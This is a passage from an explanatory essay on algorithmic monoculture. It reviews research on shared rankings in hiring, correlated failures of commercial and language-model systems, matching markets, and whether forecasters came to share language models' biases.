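Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the vendor's ranking does so 60.2% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they follow the Mallows model, one of the models in the paper. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for the firms and 2.2 for the vendor. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

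| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the vendor's ranking whatever its rival does, so both use it. Yet each firm's hire is then worth 1.239 on average, slightly less than the 1.241 they would get if neither used it. The vendor's greater accuracy raises the average value of the first hire from 1.429 to 1.478, but the value of the second falls from 1.054 to 1.000. The second hire is worse because the second firm chooses from a ranking with the same errors as the first firm's, instead of ranking the remaining candidates independently. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires her.

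Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the errors in the rankings meet certain conditions, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking creates this trap. Errors under the Mallows model always meet those conditions. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which is also common, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With some other patterns of error, a firm does better using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

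The loss is also small. In the example, it is 0.2% of the total value, or about 1% of what the firms gain over hiring at random. It occurs only if the vendor's ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one firm does better to keep its own ranking, and above it, the firms are jointly better off sharing the vendor's. One of the paper's own examples, though, has a loss of about 4%.

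Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It cites a later proof that if firms choose their rankings freely, the best achievable total value is at most twice what they reach. Hedden and Raghavan call the possible harm modest and say the gap is usually much smaller, though a factor of two still allows firms to lose half the value. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of following it. For example, a firm that expects every rival to court the top candidate could approach the fourth.

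### Failed by every system

A more common worry than the quality of hires is systemic exclusion, in which every firm rejects the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If three systems each fail 20% of people, the expected share failed by all three is 0.8%. If the actual share is 4%, the ratio is 5.

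They then ran a small experiment that controlled what the models learned from, which leaderboards can't do. Using US census data and German credit records, they trained simple models for two or three related tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same people's records, and others from separate samples. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, though not in every comparison. Their average error rates were almost identical to those of the other models, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the difference.

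Sharing a large general-purpose model can make failures coincide, but it doesn't always. When Bommasani and colleagues adapted one such model, CLIP, to two image tasks, the adapted models had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch on each task's own images. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of a narrow set of images.

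In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. They had answers from three systems for each of eleven data sets. The table shows three of these data sets, and its last column is calculated from the systems' individual error rates.

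| Data set | Best system's error rate | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Sentiment of texts (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

On many of the data sets, about half of the best system's errors were ones that both rivals also made, so switching provider would often not have helped. When an update improved a system, only about 10% of the improvement came on items that both rivals got wrong, although those items made up 27% of the system's earlier errors. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 78 such errors on WAIMAI and made 78 new ones.

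Some of this must come from difficult items and doubtful labels. On the facial expressions, all three systems failed more often when human annotators disagreed, though they also failed on some faces that people found clear. Toups and colleagues calculate that difficulty alone could explain their results if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. They call such values extreme, but the misled crowd described earlier closely resembles this case. They also point out that a person whom every system fails faces the same consequences whatever the cause.

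Human experts also share errors. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same mistakes more often than independence would predict, and the excess was larger than for two diagnostic models. But the models' shared failures varied with skin colour. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence would predict on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin colour. With only two models and two doctors, both comparisons are weak evidence about models or doctors in general.

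### A simulated job market

None of those systems was a language model. Kim and colleagues, whose leaderboard study found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, also simulated a job market in which language models screen applicants. They had 20 models rate how well each of 60 real résumés fitted each of 30 real job descriptions.

The study compared five kinds of market. In each market, all the firms were filling the same kind of job, and each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. In one kind of market, every firm used the same model. In three others, firms used different models from one company, the newest models from five companies, or models picked at random from all 20. In the last, each firm ranked the applicants at random.

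If every firm interviews a quarter of applicants and uses the same model, all the firms pick the same quarter, and 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms used randomly picked models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. If the 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, that share would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Slightly more applicants were excluded when firms used models from one company, or only the newest models, than when the models were picked at random.

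The gap between 20% and 0.3% does not measure shared error, because the 0.3% figure assumes that firms rank applicants at random. Suppose that 20 competent firms err independently, and that each firm's scores correlate with the applicants' true quality at 0.71. (The ratings of Amazon's Nova Pro, one of the 20 models, correlated with human ratings at 0.73.) Any two firms' scores would then correlate at 0.5, because both reflect quality. If the scores follow bell curves, about 21% of applicants would be rejected by all 20 firms, so firms with no errors in common could exclude as many people as the models did. Showing that shared errors matter here would require counting the well-qualified applicants whom every firm rejected.

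### Who loses when the number of jobs is fixed

The number of people who get no interview can change without changing the number who get no job. Peng and Garg (2023) point out in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that if the number of vacancies is fixed and firms want to fill them all, the same number of people end up without a job however firms rank them, though monoculture changes which people those are.

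In a theoretical hiring market, firms all want the best applicants but see only a noisy estimate of each one's quality, and applicants' preferences among firms vary at random. If all firms share one estimate, an applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at every firm, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. If each firm makes its own estimate, most of the applicants who are hired get fewer offers and often settle for a firm they like less. On average, applicants get better matches under monoculture.

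Firms do worse under monoculture, and so do some of the strongest applicants. When firms assess applicants separately, an applicant needs only one firm to recognise their quality, so almost all the best people get hired if there are many firms. If every firm uses the same estimate, one unlucky score can shut a strong applicant out of the whole market. Strong applicants may be more likely to get their first choice under monoculture but also more likely to get no job, so whether they should prefer it depends on how much they dislike risk.

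Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with their models' ratings, in a market where 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. As predicted, successful applicants got the jobs they most preferred when all firms used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. Reducing this advantage could help people who don't have time to apply widely.

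The benefit to applicants was less clear when Kim and colleagues had a language model choose the applicants' preferences instead of assigning them at random. Applicants then tended to want the same jobs, which made matches worse overall. A market with several models was hardly better for applicants than one with random rankings.

In this simulation, diversity helped firms less than the theory implies. Among the markets where firms used models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, as expected. But they did best with the newest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate, and the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

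The argument that monoculture doesn't increase exclusion depends on the number of places being fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a firm with one vacancy, but a bank can lend to everyone who seems likely to repay, and a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't use up another's. In such cases, a person whom every model misjudges loses something that nobody else gains. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, an applicant is more likely to find work when firms use different models. They reply that this assumption implicitly increases the number of jobs, which is a good reply for hiring but not for lending or medicine.

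Even when the numbers are fixed, which groups get excluded also depends on the models, as Hedden and Raghavan show. If every available model ranks some group at the bottom, a single shared model is certain to exclude the group it ranks there, while a mixture of models biased against different groups may exclude none. If no model is so extreme, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could, because a person can come second on every firm's list and get no offer. A shared model might also make bias easier to detect and correct, since there is only one ranking to check.

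### Sharing a model crowd

Firms could share a crowd of models instead of a single model. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 1,000 candidates in three markets: one where every firm used the same noisy estimate of each candidate's quality, one where each firm used its own estimate, and one where every firm used the average of all the estimates. The average did best, followed closely by separate estimates, with the single shared estimate further behind. Averaging lets every firm use all the available information in each hiring decision.

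This simulation assumes that the estimates err independently, which is the best case for averaging. Averaging would not remove errors that the models share, so those errors would reach every firm. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that correlated errors would also reduce the advantage of separate estimates, so correlation alone doesn't determine whether averaged or separate estimates are better. They also doubt that pooling is always practical, since someone would have to collect all the information that firms now gather separately.

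They think perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it can fail to explore. Suppose a hiring platform shows recruiters whichever candidates have done best so far. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, the platform stops showing her, and nobody finds out that she was good. In a simulation with two options of unknown quality, decision-makers who shared all their information and always chose the option that looked best were less likely to discover the better one than separate groups that didn't share information with each other. A shared system can avoid this by deliberately trying uncertain options, but few recruiters want to interview an uncertain candidate for the benefit of other firms.

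### Whether people absorb the models' errors

All of these job markets are theoretical or simulated. Kim and colleagues used real résumés and ratings, but no firm hired or rejected anyone. Toups and colleagues observed real commercial systems, but on test items rather than customers. Neither kind of study shows whether people who consult models come to share the models' errors.

Suppose each member of a crowd combines their own estimate with the same model's, giving the model a weight of 30%. If the model is as accurate as a typical person and all errors are independent, each member's error variance falls by 42%. But every estimate now includes the model's error, so the crowd's error variance can't fall below 0.3², or 9%, of one unaided person's. A thousand such people would together be about as accurate as eleven who had never consulted the model. As with the two firms, using the same model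 helps each person but makes a group this large less accurate.

Spiro looked for such an influence among Metaculus forecasters in his second and third studies. The second used 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the crowd had moved towards the average forecast of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

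The crowd's movements correlated with the direction of the models' forecasts at 0.20 (p = 0.007). Some of this correlation is automatic, because Spiro measured the crowd's movement and the models' distance from the same starting point, the crowd's earlier forecast. If that forecast happened to be too low, both numbers would tend to be positive. The crowd and the models could also agree because both had learned more about what would happen.

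After Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, the crowd moved 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points between its earlier forecast and theirs, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them. If the true effect were the size he observed, a study like this would have only a 23% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore evidence against the models having a large influence on the crowd, but not against a small one.

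A more serious problem is that Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, so he was testing whether people in early 2023 had moved towards forecasts that nobody could yet have read. The ChatGPT of early 2023 might have given them quite different forecasts. The later crowd forecasts also came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have been consulting it regularly. Spiro adds that Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and that the median would hardly move if only a minority of them copied a model.

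In his third study, he tested whether people's errors had come to resemble the models' errors more broadly. For each of five topics, he calculated how far forecasts were above or below the outcomes on average. The table gives the results in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets. Positive numbers mean forecasts were too high.

| Topic | Models | People before the launch | People after the launch |
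|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 24.9 | 25.0 (16 questions) | −8.1 (8 questions) |
| Society | 16.7 | 13.3 (31) | 2.7 (15) |
| Health | 12.1 | −1.6 (34) | 16.8 (6) |
| Economics | 7.9 | 0.1 (20) | 1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | 7.4 | 6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

The correlation between the models' column and people's was 0.87 (p = 0.053) before the launch and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models inherited biases people already had. He describes the monoculture as built but not yet activated, and says the danger is that the models will reinforce those biases.

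Five topics are too few to support that conclusion. Without Technology, which had only 16 questions before the launch, the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.55. Technology had eight questions after the launch, so one different outcome would have changed people's figure by 12.5 points. A permutation test found no evidence that the correlation had really changed (p = 0.92).

The early match may also be inflated, like the error correlation in Spiro's first study, because he scored people and models against the same outcomes. The table has only one column for the models, which suggests Spiro pooled their errors from both periods. If so, about three quarters of the outcomes behind that column were also used to score people before the launch, and that overlap alone would make the early match closer than the later one.

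Spiro suggests a randomised experiment in which some forecasters get help from a model and others don't. The experiment would be more informative if two groups got help, one in which everyone uses the same model and one in which people use models from different companies. Researchers could then compare how strongly errors correlate within each group on the same events. If errors correlated less among people using different models, a variety of providers would preserve some independence.
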